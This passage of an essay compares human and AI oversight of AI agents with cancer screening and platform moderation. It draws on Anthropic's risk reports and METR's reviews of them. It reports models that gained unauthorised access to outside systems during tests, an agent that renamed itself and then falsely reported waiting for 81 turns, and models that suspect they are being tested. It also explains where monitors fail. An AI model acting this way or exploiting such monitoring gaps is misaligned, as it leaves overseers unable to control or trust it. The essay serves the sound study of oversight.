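An organisation that overestimated its reviewers' accuracy by 10 percentage points would plan for far too few reviewers, and might then have to rush or skip some reviews. Reviewers' accuracy also limits how reliable the whole arrangement can be. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the agent does no better on the cases it keeps, no threshold for referring cases can raise overall reliability above 90%.

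### What outsiders could confirm about Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic also monitors the agents its own staff use. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists several layers of oversight, including monitoring after the fact, classifiers that block actions and reviews of code changes. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's previous rating was "very low".

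Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this rating for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

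The three reviewers saw an internal version of Anthropic's risk report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But the internal report was the only evidence Jurkovic and colleagues used. They could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether its account of the monitoring was accurate, because that would have required access to the transcripts or the monitors. Anthropic could also have vetoed their review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and they say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

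METR had much better access when it reviewed a different part of the same report, on the risks of AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know where they have to take METR's word, which is more than they learn from most disclosures about human involvement.

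### Whether anyone learns the right answer

A missed cancer usually becomes known within a few years. People discover some of an AI agent's mistakes much sooner, for example when a program crashes or a colleague looks for a deleted branch. They may never discover others, such as an inconvenient study left out of a research summary, because the reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

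When the correct answer isn't known, an audit's result depends on the reviewer's accuracy as well as the model's. Suppose a reviewer marks 10% of an agent's outputs as wrong. The agent's error rate is 10% if the reviewer never errs, but 20% if the reviewer misses half of all errors and raises no false alarms. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) concludes that if nobody knows how reliable reviewers are, one human label per output generally can't establish a model's accuracy.

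There is therefore still a case for random audits, but auditors need several independent opinions on some outputs, or some cases with known answers. Waiting for mistakes to surface, as screening programmes do with interval cancers, misses those that never do. The problem is worst for the most serious risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

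Evidence of ordinary mistakes is often easier to find. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A person or a separate model reading the transcript might have responded to it. However, an AI model did the annotation with the information that every run had failed, and the evidence would probably be less obvious to a monitor without that information.

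### How rare serious failures are

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

That scan missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A simple scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

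People would need about 307,000 hours to read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts at two minutes each. A random audit would not have helped much either, because even a sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four incidents, assuming each was a single transcript. Most of these transcripts did not come from security tests, so the overall rate understates the danger in the tests themselves. Still, searching for a known warning sign clearly made more sense here than sampling at random.

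People miss more targets when targets are rare. This is probably also true when they oversee AI systems, and the problem could be worse with agents. One cancer in every 90 women is common compared with four incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts. No experiment has tested reviewers at a rate anywhere near that low, and planted mistakes would measure only how well reviewers catch kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. Random audits remain useful for finding common mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, but fail for the rarest and most serious ones.

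Even a good monitor can flag more transcripts than people can read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures when many agents interact. Busy content platforms have the same shortage of reviewer hours, but operators can add AI agents in minutes, much faster than the months it takes to train more reviewers.

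### Whether the reviewer knows more than the model

Human review is easiest to defend when the reviewer is the expert. That is no longer a safe assumption, even for judging whether an agent finished its task. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared three ways of reviewing one company's agent:

| Reviewer | Correct | Share of finished tasks recognised | Share of "finished" verdicts that were right |
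|---|---|---|---|
| AI model alone | 75.6% | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| Person alone | 67.9% | 73.1% | 51.3% |
| Both together | 82.1% | 76.9% | 71.4% |

People were too generous in judging whether tasks were finished, and almost half of the tasks they called finished were not. The AI was too strict and missed nearly half of the finished tasks. Together they did better than either alone, so their mistakes must have differed. But the percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 78 cases, and the researchers gave no confidence intervals, so the advantage of combining people and AI could be partly due to chance.

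As models improve, there is less reason to think that people know more than a model and can therefore correct it. In the fact-checking experiment, people improved GPT-4o's results but would probably have made GPT-5.6 Sol's worse.

Users are still better than any model at judging what they wanted. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its classifier had let through, it found that in most cases the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for old branches to be cleaned up knows whether that includes the shared ones. The same user may know much less about whether a 400-line code change is secure, so their approval of it is a weaker safeguard.

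### Whether the monitor has the same blind spots

Double reading works because two radiologists don't miss all the same cancers. With AI agents, it is typical to have one advanced model monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). If developers trained both on similar data in similar ways, the monitor may miss the same things as the agent.

Anthropic's classifier avoids one source of shared error. It is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to classify a dangerous action as safe. In tests, it did worse when it was given both the explanations and the results of the agent's commands. Withholding the explanations resembles asking a radiologist for an opinion before showing the AI's answer. It doesn't help with blind spots that come from training, which the classifier and the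 agent may share because both run on Claude models.

The lesson about overlapping evidence therefore still applies, and to two models at least as much as to a person and a model. Agreement between two similar models is weak evidence that an action is safe. A monitor from another developer would probably share fewer blind spots with the model it checks, and a fixed rule, such as never deleting anything on a shared server without permission, would share fewer still. People also have different blind spots from models, which is a good reason to have them read a few transcripts that the monitor passed.

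### Whether the agent can respond to being watched

People who post on social media can learn a platform's rules and change what they write, whereas a scan stays the same whoever reads it. AI agents may be more like the people who post, since UK AISI reports that some models' outputs include suspicions that they are being tested.

When a model voices suspicion that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The suspicion does not prove that the model behaves differently as a result, or that it means to deceive anyone. If a radiology model catches 90% of cancers in a fair sample of old scans, a hospital can expect roughly the same on similar new ones. A developer can't be as confident that an agent will behave the same way outside a test it may have recognised.

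Test results from screening therefore carry over poorly on this point. The experience of platforms is a better guide, because they have to keep updating their models as users adapt. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening, some faster than they had expected.

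Limits on what an agent can do carry over better to AI oversight, because they don't depend on anyone noticing bad behaviour. Schwab's trial bars the AI from moving money, which protects clients even if the model behaves differently when observed.

### Approving actions or auditing the system

The main argument for keeping people on individual decisions is that some harm cannot be undone. A user who refuses a command prevents the mistaken payment or deleted database that an auditor would find too late. The user also knows what they meant, which software often gets wrong. Anthropic says that its classifier should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

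One reason to move people to audits is that someone who approves hundreds of commands a day will probably stop reading them. Looking at one command at a time also hides mistakes that build up over many steps. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A careful user might have refused the name change, but each later report would have looked harmless. Across the 95 failed runs, the typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through, long before its effects showed.

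Some failures are in the oversight system itself, and people approving commands would not see them. Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers for chemical and biological risks had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, also lists a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources but were not monitored. An auditor could find such problems by checking which agents the monitors cover, without judging individual actions.

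Audits need people who can see the records and are free to report what they find, but METR had only partial access in October. Auditors also need to know how much to check, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) reports that there is no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review.

People could sensibly approve the few actions that are hard to undo and audit the rest. Suppose 5 of an agent's 500 daily actions are irreversible. At two minutes each, approving all 500 would take nearly 17 hours, while approving the 5 would take 10 minutes. But software would have to pick out those 5, and if it misclassified an irreversible action as routine, nobody would review it before it went ahead. Auditors should therefore sample the actions that went ahead unapproved and check whether any should have gone to a person.
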